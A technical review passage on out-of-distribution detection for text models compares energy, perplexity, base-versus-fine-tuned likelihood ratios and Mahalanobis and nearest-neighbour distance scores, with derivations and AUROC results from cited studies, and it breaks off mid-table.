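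According to *TriScore* (2026), energy is stronger than MSP in many large-scale settings because it keeps the scale of the logits, which softmax discards. But some classes get high logits on all ID data, regardless of the evidence in a particular input, and energy mixes this bias with the signal. *TriScore* subtracts each class's average ID logit before computing the energy. Another reason for caution is that training does not directly control the level that energy measures, because cross-entropy depends only on differences between logits. Adding 3 to both of B's logits would give B the same energy as A without changing its loss.

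For $T=1$, the negative of the energy lies between the top logit and the top logit plus $\log K$. With two labels the difference is at most 0.69, so the energy is close to the negative of the top logit. Consistent with this, *On Prefix-tuning for Lightweight Out-of-distribution Detection* (Ouyang, Cao and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly identical results for energy and the top logit, using the language model BERT fine-tuned as a classifier. When the ID data were IMDB film reviews and the OOD data were Yelp business reviews, both scores had an AUROC of 0.765. On CLINC150, a set of requests to a voice assistant in which the OOD requests have none of the 150 known intents, energy had 0.976 and the top logit 0.975. AUROC varied much more with the kind of shift than with the choice of score. *SCOPE* (2026), a study of detectors for services built on large language models, likewise finds that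 the performance of MSP and energy varies sharply across domains.

### Perplexity

A language model reads a text of $n$ tokens from left to right and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Multiplying these gives the likelihood $p(x)$ of the whole text. Perplexity is the average surprise per token, converted back from logarithms:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

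A language model fine-tuned on film reviews might give the three words in "a beautiful movie" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. Their product is 0.008 and the perplexity is 5, the same as if the model had chosen among five equally likely words at every step. For "a beautiful book", the last probability drops to 0.004 and the perplexity rises to about 23.

### Why the two kinds of score respond to different shifts

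Background features, which don't depend on the label, cancel out of an ideal classifier's probabilities. Arora and colleagues built a simulation in which this holds exactly and both $p(y \mid x)$ and $p(x)$ are known. The two classes are equally common. Each input is a vector of semantic features $x_s$ and background features $x_b$, with independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 on every feature. The class means are $[\mu_s, \mu_b]$ and $[-\mu_s, \mu_b]$, so the classes differ only in their semantic features. The ideal classifier's log-odds are

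$$\log\frac{p(y=1\mid x)}{p(y=0\mid x)} = \tfrac12\lVert x_s+\mu_s\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\lVert x_s-\mu_s\rVert^2 = 2\,\mu_s^\top x_s$$

Both classes contribute the same background term, $\tfrac12\lVert x_b-\mu_b\rVert^2$, and it drops out of the subtraction. It remains in the density:

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac12\lVert x_b-\mu_b\rVert^2 + g(x_s) + \text{constant}$$

where $g$ depends on the semantic features alone. Now move each of $m$ background features by an amount $\alpha$. The average of $\lVert x_b-\mu_b\rVert^2$ rises from $m$ to $m(1+\alpha^2)$, while its standard deviation on ID data is $\sqrt{2m}$. With 160 background features and $\alpha = 0.5$, the rise is 40 and the standard deviation is about 18, so the density detects the shift easily. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the rise is only 1.6, far too small to notice in a single input. The classifier's confidence is unaffected in both cases.

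Confidence generally beat density when Arora and colleagues instead replaced some of the semantic features, using data with 40 semantic and 160 background features. The two scores performed similarly only when the shift was large enough for both to detect or too small for either. Density is at a disadvantage here because it includes the random variation of the 160 background features, which haven't changed.

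### Twelve domain shifts and two sets of new classes

Arora and colleagues then compared the scores on 14 pairs of real datasets. MSP came from a RoBERTa classifier with 110 million parameters, and perplexity from GPT-2, a language model of similar size, which they fine-tuned to predict the ID text. Twelve pairs were domain shifts in sentiment analysis or natural language inference. In the other two, the OOD texts belonged to categories absent from training. The table gives eight of the pairs:

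| ID data | OOD data | Perplexity AUROC | MSP AUROC | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film | Yelp, businesses | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 |
| IMDB, film | Yelp, businesses | 0.779 | 0.671 | −0.1 |
| Yelp, businesses | SST-2, film | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 |
| SNLI, inference | RTE, inference | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 |
| RTE, inference | SNLI, inference | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 |
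| MNLI, inference | RTE, inference | 0.680 | 0.765 | −8.3 |
| Top 5 news categories | 36 other categories | 0.602 | 0.789 | no correct label |
| 4 Wikipedia classes | 10 other classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | no correct label |

Perplexity did better than MSP on 11 of the 12 domain shifts, all except MNLI to RTE, and MSP did better on both sets of new classes. Controlled experiments gave the same pattern. Appending unrelated text to SST-2 reviews, from one source for ID and another for OOD, improved detection with perplexity, and longer text improved it more. Moving more news categories from the ID set to the OOD set improved detection with MSP.

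The first row shows a shift that is easy to detect but doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. Perplexity separates SST-2 from Yelp almost perfectly: at a threshold that catches 95% of the Yelp reviews, it flags only 5.2% of the SST-2 reviews. But the classifier is right on 94.4% of Yelp reviews, slightly more than on SST-2. Of 1,000 Yelp reviews, the detector would flag 950 and the classifier would get only 56 wrong, so at least 894 of the flags would fall on correct answers.

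MSP's poor result on the same pair fits a pattern across the 12 domain shifts. In the five where accuracy fell by more than 6 points, MSP's AUROC was between 0.756 and 0.859. In the other seven it was between 0.451 and 0.671. Perplexity's ranges for the same two groups largely overlap, at 0.680 to 0.989 and 0.757 to 0.987. So in these tests MSP was weak at detecting a new domain mainly when the shift did little harm to accuracy. Arora and colleagues' explanation is that a well-calibrated classifier is confident on OOD inputs it gets right, and they suggest that adapting the model may be a better use of effort than detecting such shifts. Because the pattern is across whole datasets, it doesn't establish that MSP picks out individual errors, and the earlier chest X-ray and AI-text examples show how confident a model can be when it is wrong.

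Slighter shifts are harder to detect with perplexity. MNLI contains sentence pairs from several genres, and Arora and colleagues trained on each of five genres in turn and tested on the other four. Perplexity's AUROC ranged from 0.606, for a model trained on the magazine *Slate* and tested on fiction, to 0.927, for one trained on travel guides and tested on telephone conversations. MSP's AUROC was between 0.453 and 0.592. The change in accuracy ranged from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 5.3. A simple classifier trained only on word counts from both genres told them apart with an AUROC of at least 0.927 in every case. The genres' vocabularies therefore differ clearly, and perplexity misses much of the difference.

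Real classifiers may also learn some background features. When Arora and colleagues switched to the larger, 355-million-parameter version of RoBERTa, MSP got much better at telling Yelp from IMDB, but its detection of new classes hardly changed. They speculate that the larger model represents some background features. If so, its confidence detects the domain better because it depends on features irrelevant to the answer.

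### When unfamiliar text has a high likelihood

A model trained on one kind of text often fails to assign lower likelihoods to other kinds. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) recount an example of this failure in image models in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*. Nalisnick and others found in 2018 that models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images.

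An identity explains how this can happen. Let $q$ be the distribution the inputs really come from and $p$ the model's distribution. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[\log p(x)] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ measures the source's own unpredictability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is the extra surprise caused by the model's poor fit to the source, and it is zero only when the fit is perfect. An OOD source with low entropy can therefore have a higher average likelihood than the ID data even though the model fits it worse. Images of house numbers have low entropy because they are simple, and formulaic or repetitive text is the equivalent in language.

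Arora and colleagues tested perplexity and MSP on datasets designed to expose weaknesses in inference models. One set appends "and true is true" five times to ordinary MNLI examples. Perplexity's AUROC on it was 0.196, far below chance, because GPT-2 assigns high probability to repeated text. It was 0.045 on another set, in which the second sentence repeats the first with one word replaced by its opposite. Perplexity did much better on HANS (0.983), whose template sentences are built to mislead classifiers that rely on overlapping words. MSP scored only 0.550 on HANS, because a classifier that relies on word overlap is confident even when the overlap is misleading.

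Text length is an even larger problem for raw likelihood than for perplexity, because every extra token multiplies the likelihood by a number below one. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.2 each give a log-likelihood of −80, and ten tokens with a probability of 0.05 each give −30, so the shorter text looks more normal although each of its tokens is a quarter as likely. When Zhang and colleagues used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of long online posts, as ID data and SST-2's short film passages as OOD data, the likelihood from Llama-7B had an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that the newsgroup post had the lower likelihood in more than 99% of pairs.

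Dividing by length removes that error, but the score still depends on how predictable the source is. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports results for Pythia-160M, a small language model, with its pre-training corpus, the Pile, as the ID data. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.992 on Twitter posts, 0.651 on 4chan posts, and 0.483, about chance, on a set of reports. For images, *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) suggests that the problem may lie partly in what the likelihood is computed on. Likelihoods computed on an encoder's internal features performed about as well as the best existing methods, though not with every type of encoder.

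### The ratio between the base model and the fine-tuned model

Dividing one likelihood by another can cancel the part that comes from the text's own predictability. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistics, identifies the best such division. Suppose ID texts have distribution $p_{\text{in}}$ and OOD texts have distribution $p_{\text{out}}$, and consider the rule that flags a text when

$$\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} > \lambda$$

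Let $R$ be the set of texts this rule flags and $A$ any other set with the same false alarm rate. Write $1_R(x)$ for 1 if $x$ is in $R$ and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\sum_x \bigl(1_R(x)-1_A(x)\bigr)\bigl(p_{\text{out}}(x)-\lambda\,p_{\text{in}}(x)\bigr) \geq 0$$

No term in the sum is negative. If only $R$ contains the text, the first bracket is 1 and the second is positive. If only $A$ contains it, the first is −1 and the second is zero or negative. Both sets have the same false alarm rate, so the $p_{\text{in}}$ terms cancel, which leaves $\sum_{x\in R} p_{\text{out}}(x) \geq \sum_{x\in A} p_{\text{out}}(x)$. This means no other rule with the same false alarm rate catches more OOD texts.

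The difficulty is that nobody knows $p_{\text{out}}$ in advance. Using likelihood alone amounts to assuming that it is uniform, as if OOD text were random strings of characters. Zhang and colleagues substitute the base model, the language model as it was before fine-tuning, on the grounds that its pre-training covered a very wide range of human language. With $\theta$ for the base model's weights and $\theta'$ for the fine-tuned ones, their score is

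$$S(x) = \frac{p_{\theta}(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}$$

In the example of the model fine-tuned on film reviews, the base model might give "a beautiful movie" and "a beautiful book" the same likelihood, 0.0001. If fine-tuning raises the likelihood of the film phrase to 0.008, its score is 0.0001/0.008, or 0.0125. If fine-tuning lowers the likelihood of the book phrase to 0.00008, its score is 1.25. The ratio measures how much fine-tuning changed the likelihood of a text, and it is high when fine-tuning raised that likelihood only slightly or lowered it.

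The base model has of course met film reviews too, but this needn't spoil the ranking. If its distribution is a mixture, with a share $\pi$ of ID text and the rest OOD, then

$$\frac{p_{\theta}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

This increases with the ideal ratio. Ouyang and colleagues used the same score two years earlier, with its direction reversed, and justified it similarly. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a text is ID is proportional to $p(x\mid\text{ID})/p(x)$, and the base model estimates $p(x)$. Both arguments assume that the OOD part of the base model's distribution resembles the OOD text that actually arrives.

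The method takes little extra work for anyone who already has both models. With LoRA, switching off the small correction restores the base model. The method requires a language model fine-tuned to predict the input text, so it doesn't work with a classifier such as RoBERTa.

### How well the ratio works

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models with LoRA, using no class labels. In the far-OOD tests, they kept 20 Newsgroups as the ID data. The Llama-7B ratio scored 1.000 on both SST-2 and IMDB, where likelihood had scored 0.008 and 0.755 respectively. Far-OOD tests of this kind are too easy to be much use for comparing the ratio with other methods, since an earlier method based on distances between RoBERTa's internal representations already scored between 0.990 and 1.000.

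The near-OOD tests used requests to digital assistants, with some intents held out:

| Dataset | Likelihood, Llama-7B | Ratio, Llama-7B | Ratio, Llama-13B | Method using class labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.982 |

The ratio beat likelihood on all three. On CLINC150 it did much worse than the method that used labels, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to the information in 150 separate classes.

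The ratio can do worse than likelihood, as Zhang and colleagues found when they tested both on spam. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on legitimate messages only and treated spam as OOD. On the Enron emails the ratio had an AUROC of 0.991, against 0.721 for likelihood, but on SMS messages it had 0.866, against 0.960. SMS spam often contains deliberate misspellings, which have a low probability under both the base model and the fine-tuned model, so the evidence partly cancels in the ratio. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) supports this explanation. For the language model OLMo, the perplexity of a statement closely follows how often its word sequences occur in the pre-training corpus, so a base model poorly represents kinds of text that were rare there. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the base model with a second model fine-tuned on spam, the AUROC on SMS messages rose to 1.000.

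Questions put to a chatbot can be too short for the ratio to work on. Zhang and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model answer each question $q$ and then computed the ratio in four ways: for the question, for the answer $a$ alone, for the two together, and for the answer given the question. The last is the ratio for the pair divided by the ratio for the question:

$$S_{a\mid q} = \frac{p_{\theta}(a\mid q)}{p_{\theta'}(a\mid q)} = \frac{S_{q,a}}{S_q}$$

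The idea is that a specialised model gives odd answers outside its field. MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, responded to a question about whether the US has nuclear power plants by calculating the percentage of states that have them. The table gives AUROCs for three specialised models:

| Model and its own questions | OOD questions | $S_q$ | $S_a$ | $S_{q,a}$ | $S_{a\mid q}$ |
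|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-7B, MATH | SQuAD 2.0, reading comprehension | 0.214 | 0.638 | 0.653 | 0.739 |
| MetaMath-7B, MATH | PIQA, everyday physics | 0.968 | 0.921 | 0.987 | 0.988 |
| Law model, CaseHOLD | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.246 | 0.908 | 0.205 | 0.392 |
| Law model, CaseHOLD | PIQA | 0.924 | 0.992 | 0.854 | 0.005 |
| Medical model, PubMedQA | SQuAD 2.0 | 0.902 | 0.794 | 0.897 | 0.576 |

The answer-only score $S_a$ has the highest AUROC in only 3 of 18 comparisons, all with the law model, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that it consistently does best. It is the safest choice because its lowest AUROC is 0.496, while each of the others drops to 0.205 or below in at least one comparison. But a team would need its own OOD questions to learn which version suits its model, and a version chosen without them can do much worse than chance.

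### Smaller models and the dispute over scale

Ratios of this sort are older than large language models. *Likelihood Ratios and Generative Classifiers for Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection* (Gangal et al., 2019) compared a language model of ID requests with a "background" model trained on scrambled text, and found that likelihood alone was not enough to separate ID requests from OOD ones. *Towards Textual Out-of-Domain Detection without In-Domain Labels* (Jin, Gao et al., 2022) tried the ratio between the original GPT-2 and a fine-tuned version. The ratio performed worse than the paper's own method, which clusters the ID texts and trains a model to keep the clusters apart.

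Zhang and colleagues reply that GPT-2 is very small by current standards, in both parameters and training data. They reran the clustering method on their own data splits. It scored 0.990 on ROSTD, 0.963 on SNIPS and 0.902 on CLINC150, slightly below the Llama-7B ratio on each. These results are evidence against the claim that the ratio is inferior, but they don't show that scale made the difference, because Zhang and colleagues did not run the GPT-2 ratio on the same splits.

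Other results count against scale as the main explanation. Llama-13B did no better than Llama-7B overall. In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026), the ratio from Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 beat the ratio from the 2-billion one in only 2 of 11 comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues got good results with the smallest GPT-2. They froze its weights and trained only a prefix, a set of vectors placed before the text at every layer. Their ratio scored 0.928 on CLINC150. On IMDB against Yelp it scored 0.993, compared with 0.889 for perplexity and 0.908 for a ratio with a scrambled-text background model.

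### When the shift is slight

The case for the base model is strongest when the arriving text is nothing like the fine-tuning data. Taking the average of the log ratio over a source $q$ shows what happens otherwise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\log\frac{p_{\theta}(x)}{p_{\theta'}(x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\theta'}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_{\theta})$$

The ratio's advantage over likelihood is that the entropy of the source cancels, so the average depends only on how well the two models fit the source. The fine-tuned model fits film reviews better, so their average is negative. The base model probably fits legal contracts better, which would make their average positive. Book reviews are harder to detect because fine-tuning on film reviews teaches a model to expect reviews. In the invented example, it raised the likelihood of "a beautiful" from 0.001 to 0.02, and only "book" lowered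 the phrase's likelihood. A long book review that shares many opinion words with film reviews could easily be more likely under the fine-tuned model. The base model would then describe the deployment data worse, contrary to the assumption behind the score. The ratio can still separate the two sites, but only if fine-tuning improved the fit to film reviews by clearly more than the fit to book reviews.

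Evidence on how often that holds is mixed. Ouyang and colleagues' 0.993 on film and business reviews is encouraging, but they chose the prefix length and stopping point on a validation set that included 10,000 Yelp reviews, which developers facing an unknown shift would not have. Shaheen and Mendelson tested a finer distinction with AG News, a dataset of news articles on four topics. They fine-tuned on one topic at a time and treated the other three as OOD, so the style stayed the same. The ratio's AUROC was between 0.73 and 0.82, compared with above 0.99 for the same models on far-OOD data. At the 95% threshold, it accepted 67% to 80% of the OOD articles. A detector that Shaheen and Mendelson built from the base model's internal features scored between 0.81 and 0.98 on the same topics, so the base model contained information that the ratio missed. Some articles do fit more than one topic,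 since a story about a technology company's earnings belongs to both business and technology.

The ratio also adds up evidence token by token, so an opening that resembles the ID data makes the whole text look more like ID data. Ouyang and colleagues found that the OOD requests the ratio missed on CLINC150 tended to start with the same two words as ID requests, such as "can you" or "what is". GPT-2 scores those words before it reaches the part that makes the request unusual.

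Developers can test, without labels, the assumption that the base model is a good stand-in for their deployment text. They compare the two models' average log-likelihood on a sample of that text, and if the fine-tuned model's is higher, the assumption fails. They can then fine-tune a second copy of the base model on the sample and use it as the numerator, as Zhang and colleagues did with spam. The same change raised Ouyang and colleagues' AUROC on CLINC150 from 0.928 to 0.954, with only 250 OOD requests for training.

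## Scores from distances between internal representations

A distance score compares the model's internal vector for an input with the vectors of ID examples, and treats an input far from all of them as OOD. In tests on text, distances have detected both new domains and new classes better than probabilities have. Vectors from the pre-trained model are better for detecting a change of source or style, while those from the fine-tuned model are better for detecting new classes.

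### From a text to a vector

A language model splits a text into tokens and assigns each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Each layer then revises every token's vector using the vectors of other tokens. The base version of RoBERTa has 12 layers and uses vectors of 768 numbers.

A distance score usually needs one vector $z$ for the whole text. BERT and RoBERTa add a special token at the start of every text, and researchers often use its vector from the last layer. They can also average all the token vectors. LLaMA processes text from left to right, so only the last token's vector can reflect the whole text, and Liu and colleagues used that vector.

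### Mahalanobis distance

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input is from the nearest class of ID examples, allowing for how much those examples vary in each direction. Developers can compute it in four steps:

1. Run the $N$ labelled training texts through the model and collect their vectors.
2. Average the $N_c$ vectors in each class $c$ to get the class centre $\mu_c$.
3. Compute one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ from the differences between the vectors and their class centres.
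4. For a new text, compute the squared distance to every centre and keep the smallest.

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i, \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

$$\text{MD}(x) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates. Negative film reviews centre on (0, 0) and positive ones on (4, 0). In both classes each coordinate has a variance of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.8. Then

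$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

and an input that differs from a centre by $(a, b)$ has a squared distance of $(a^2 - 1.6ab + b^2)/0.36$. Take two book reviews:

| Review | Vector | Ordinary distance to negative centre | Squared Mahalanobis distance to negative | Squared Mahalanobis distance to positive | Score |
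|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 1.1 | 41.1 | 1.1 |
| B | (1, −1) | 1.41 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 10.0 |

Reviews A and B are the same Euclidean distance from the negative centre, but B's score is nine times A's because its two coordinates differ from the centre in opposite directions. In film reviews, they usually rise and fall together.

### Nearest-neighbour and cosine scores

The Mahalanobis score fits a Gaussian distribution to each class and assumes that all classes have the same covariance. A nearest-neighbour score avoids both assumptions. It scales every vector to length 1 and takes the distance from the new vector to the $k$-th closest ID vector:

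$$\text{kNN}(x) = \lVert \hat z - \hat z_{(k)}\rVert, \qquad \hat z = \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}$$

The cosine score is one minus the highest cosine similarity between the new vector and any ID vector. For vectors of length 1, $\lVert a-b\rVert^2 = 2(1-\cos(a,b))$, so the cosine score ranks inputs exactly as the nearest-neighbour score does with $k=1$. Neither score needs class labels.

Both can also work with very little data. A covariance matrix for 768 numbers has 295,296 distinct entries to estimate. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B with one example per class, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.5, because each example was its own class centre and the covariance was zero. The cosine score still had an AUROC between 0.905 and 0.991 on their four datasets.

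### Two corrections to the Mahalanobis distance

With hundreds of coordinates, a difference in a few of them can disappear in the total. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, show this by splitting the distance to a class centre into a sum over uncorrelated directions:

$$\text{MD} = \sum_{d=1}^{D}\frac{l_d^2}{\lambda_d}$$

Here $l_d$ is the input's distance from the centre along direction $d$, and $\lambda_d$ is the variance of ID vectors in that direction. For Gaussian ID vectors, each term has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum over 768 directions is about 768, with a standard deviation of 39. An OOD input that is four standard deviations from the centre in one direction, and ordinary in all the others, scores only about 16 more.

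Their remedy, relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training vectors without regard to class:

$$\text{RMD}(x) = \min_c\bigl[\text{MD}_c(z) - \text{MD}_0(z)\bigr]$$

The two terms cancel in any direction where every class has the same average. The relative distance is a likelihood ratio, like the ratio between a base model and a fine-tuned one, but computed on vectors. With BERT before fine-tuning, using it instead of the plain distance raised AUROC on CLINC150's unknown requests from 0.755 to 0.920. After fine-tuning, the plain distance reached 0.979 and the relative distance 0.976. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions.

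The subtraction is a poor choice for detecting domain shift. Background features don't depend on the label, so the classes have the same average in those directions, and the subtraction removes the evidence that a review is about a book. Ren and colleagues tested it only on new classes.

The second correction concerns vector length. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that lengths in many image classifiers vary far more than the Gaussian assumption allows. In one such network, long vectors got high scores and short vectors got low ones, whether the image was ID or OOD. Many OOD images had short vectors, so the detector accepted 58.2% of OOD images at the 95% threshold. With a less accurate classifier whose vector lengths were more regular, it accepted 31.3%. Plain black images also often passed, because they produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

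Müller and Hein scale every vector to length 1 before computing the centres, the covariance and the distances. This consistently improved detection across 44 image classifiers. They didn't test it on text, but the scaling takes almost no effort to try, and nearest-neighbour scores already include it.

### New domains and new classes

Most early work on distances in text used fine-tuned vectors. In 2023, two studies of RoBERTa showed that this was often the wrong choice. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, compared vectors from before and after fine-tuning on both kinds of shift. Their domain shifts were between SST-2's short film passages and IMDB's long film reviews, and between toxic-comment datasets from Twitter and Wikipedia, each in both directions. For new classes, they held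 out categories from two news datasets and used the unknown requests in CLINC150 and ROSTD. The table gives average AUROCs:

| Score | Domain shift | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.655 | 0.778 |
| Perplexity | 0.743 | 0.610 |
| Mahalanobis, pre-trained vectors | 0.933 | 0.742 |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned vectors | 0.723 | 0.885 |
| Nearest neighbour, pre-trained vectors | 0.927 | 0.787 |
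| Nearest neighbour, fine-tuned vectors | 0.726 | 0.895 |

Fine-tuning lowered the Mahalanobis score's AUROC on domain shift by 0.21 and raised it on new classes by 0.14. The nearest-neighbour score changed in the same way, so the cause is the vectors rather than the formula.

The 0.933 is an average over easy and hard dataset pairs. With SST-2 as the ID data, the detector accepted 0.01% of IMDB reviews before fine-tuning and 91.3% after. With Wikipedia comments as the ID data, it accepted 73.7% of tweets before fine-tuning and 96.3% after. IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 passages 19, so length alone almost separates them. Film and book reviews of similar length would be a harder test.

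The choice of RoBERTa-base also favoured the pre-trained detector. On the same domain shifts, the detector's average FPR95 was 29.9% with RoBERTa-base, 60.6% with BERT and 58.7% with the larger RoBERTa. In all three models, fine-tuning made domain shift harder to detect and new classes easier to detect.

Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023), in *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, reached a similar result with RoBERTa-base. When the ID data were 20 Newsgroups posts, the Mahalanobis score on pre-trained vectors had an FPR95 of 0% on six other datasets and 1.2% on IMDB. After ordinary fine-tuning, the FPR95 ranged from 8.7% to 28.5%. These tests changed both the source and the task, but in a test that kept the same two labels, from IMDB to SST-2, fine-tuning raised the FPR95 from 0.4% to 61.8%. Fine-tuning improved detection of unseen categories from the same news dataset, raising the AUROC from 0.550, barely above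 chance, to 0.877.

As with perplexity, a score can detect a new domain accurately and still predict errors poorly, because a classifier trained on IMDB classifies most SST-2 passages correctly.

### Why fine-tuning hides a new domain

Fine-tuning trains a model to separate the labels, and the model can lose information irrelevant to them. Chen and colleagues tested this with probes, small classifiers that predict some property of a text from its vector. One probe predicted sentence length, and the other predicted whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. As RoBERTa was fine-tuned on SST-2, its sentiment accuracy tended to rise, while the accuracy of both probes and the AUROC for detecting IMDB reviews fell. This evidence is a correlation, but the link is direct for length, which is the clearest difference between the two datasets.

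Uppaal and colleagues measured how fine-tuning changes the arrangement of the vectors. Before fine-tuning, the centres of the 20 newsgroup classes were on average 1.5 degrees apart, and a post was on average 4.3 degrees from its class centre. The whole dataset effectively formed one tight cluster, well away from other kinds of text. After one pass of fine-tuning, the centres were 91 degrees apart. Text from other tasks then landed in the gaps between the class clusters, where it was harder to separate from ID text. The problem is worse when the new domain has the same labels. Chen and colleagues' plots show the new domain's texts almost on top of the ID clusters, as one would expect if favourable book reviews end up among favourable film reviews.

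If lost information is the cause, gentler fine-tuning should help. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to preserve the pre-trained features: RecAdam, an optimiser that penalises movement away from the original weights; a tenfold learning rate for the output layer; and training the output layer before everything else, which had improved accuracy after large image shifts. They also tested a margin-based loss that draws texts of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. All rows but the last use the plain Mahalanobis score, and the figures are average FPR95:

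| Treatment | Domain shift | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 29.9% | 70.7% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% |
| RecAdam | 78.4% | 33.1% |
| Faster output layer | 76.2% | 31.6% |
| Output layer first | 60.3% | 41.6% |
| Margin-based loss | 51.7% | 37.6% |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% |

The treatments recovered part of the loss on domain shift. Stopping early also helped in Uppaal and colleagues' experiments. In one comparison, AUROC fell from 0.955 after one pass through the training data to 0.919 after ten. Freezing the features altogether lowered accuracy too much. On 20 Newsgroups, training only the output layer for 100 passes gave 61% accuracy, while ten passes of full fine-tuning gave 86%.

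### Using both sets of vectors

GNOME, Chen and colleagues' own method, keeps the pre-trained model for detection alongside the fine-tuned one. It computes a Mahalanobis distance in each, standardises both using ID validation data, and averages them:

$$\text{GNOME}(x) = \frac12\left[\frac{\text{MD}_{\text{pre}}(x)-m_{\text{pre}}}{s_{\text{pre}}} + \frac{\text{MD}_{\text{ft}}(x)-m_{\text{ft}}}{s_{\text{ft}}}\right]$$

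Here $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out ID texts. Suppose the pre-trained distance on film reviews has a mean of 800 and a standard deviation of 50, and the fine-tuned distance has a mean of 700 and a standard deviation of 100. A book review with distances of 950 and 720 is 3 and 0.2 standard deviations above the respective means, so its score is the average, 1.6. A text on an unfamiliar subject, with distances of 820 and 1,000, is 0.4 and 3 standard deviations above them and scores 1.7. Either kind of shift can raise the score, though averaging halves the effect of a shift that raises only one of the distances.

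This dilution explains why GNOME did slightly worse than the better single distance on each kind of shift. Its average FPR95 over both kinds was 36.5%, compared with 50.3% for the pre-trained distance and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. When the OOD text came from a different task, combining both shifts, GNOME's FPR95 was 13.0% and the next best method's was 17.9%. GNOME requires a second pass through a model, though a team that used LoRA doesn't have to store a second model.

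### Larger language models

Some distance scores work less well on RoBERTa, which dates from 2019, because its vectors all point in nearly the same direction. Liu and colleagues found that the average cosine similarity between two CLINC150 requests was 0.999 in RoBERTa-large, compared with 0.473 in LLaMA-7B, released in 2023. LLaMA's vectors are more widely spread, which gives the cosine score more variation to use. Liu and colleagues call them isotropic, meaning spread evenly in all directions, but an even spread would give an average near zero.

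They tested LLaMA models with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters before any fine-tuning. On far-OOD text, the Mahalanobis and cosine scores had AUROCs of at least 0.990 at every size. Near-OOD text was harder. In these tests, half of CLINC150's banking or travel intents were ID and the other half OOD. The table gives results for the cosine score:

| Model | Banking AUROC | Banking FPR95 | Travel AUROC | Travel FPR95 |
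|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.891 | 58.7% | 0.887 | 73.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.903 | 51.4% | 0.922 | 73.0% |
| LLaMA-30B | 0.910 | 42.4% | 0.928 | 52.3% |
| LLaMA-65B | 0.956 | 20.0% | 0.976 | 7.6% |
| LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned | 0.964 | 14.7% | 0.978 | 4.9% |

Fine-tuning the smallest model thus did slightly more for near-OOD detection than using one nine times as large.

Liu and colleagues compared two ways of fine-tuning LLaMA. Generative fine-tuning trains the model to write the label as its next words, while discriminative fine-tuning replaces its output layer with a new classification layer. With SST-2 as the ID data, discriminative fine-tuning made the distance scores worse at detecting OOD text as training continued, much as in RoBERTa. Generative fine-tuning largely avoided this problem. Class clusters still formed, but OOD text stayed clearly apart from them. This may be because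 a new classification layer starts with random weights, so the features have to change more to fit it, whereas generative fine-tuning keeps an output layer that already works.

The results look contradictory until the tests stand side by side. All figures are AUROCs for the Mahalanobis score:

| Change from ID to OOD data | Model and study | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
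| New source, same labels | RoBERTa-base, Chen and colleagues | 0.933 | 0.723 |
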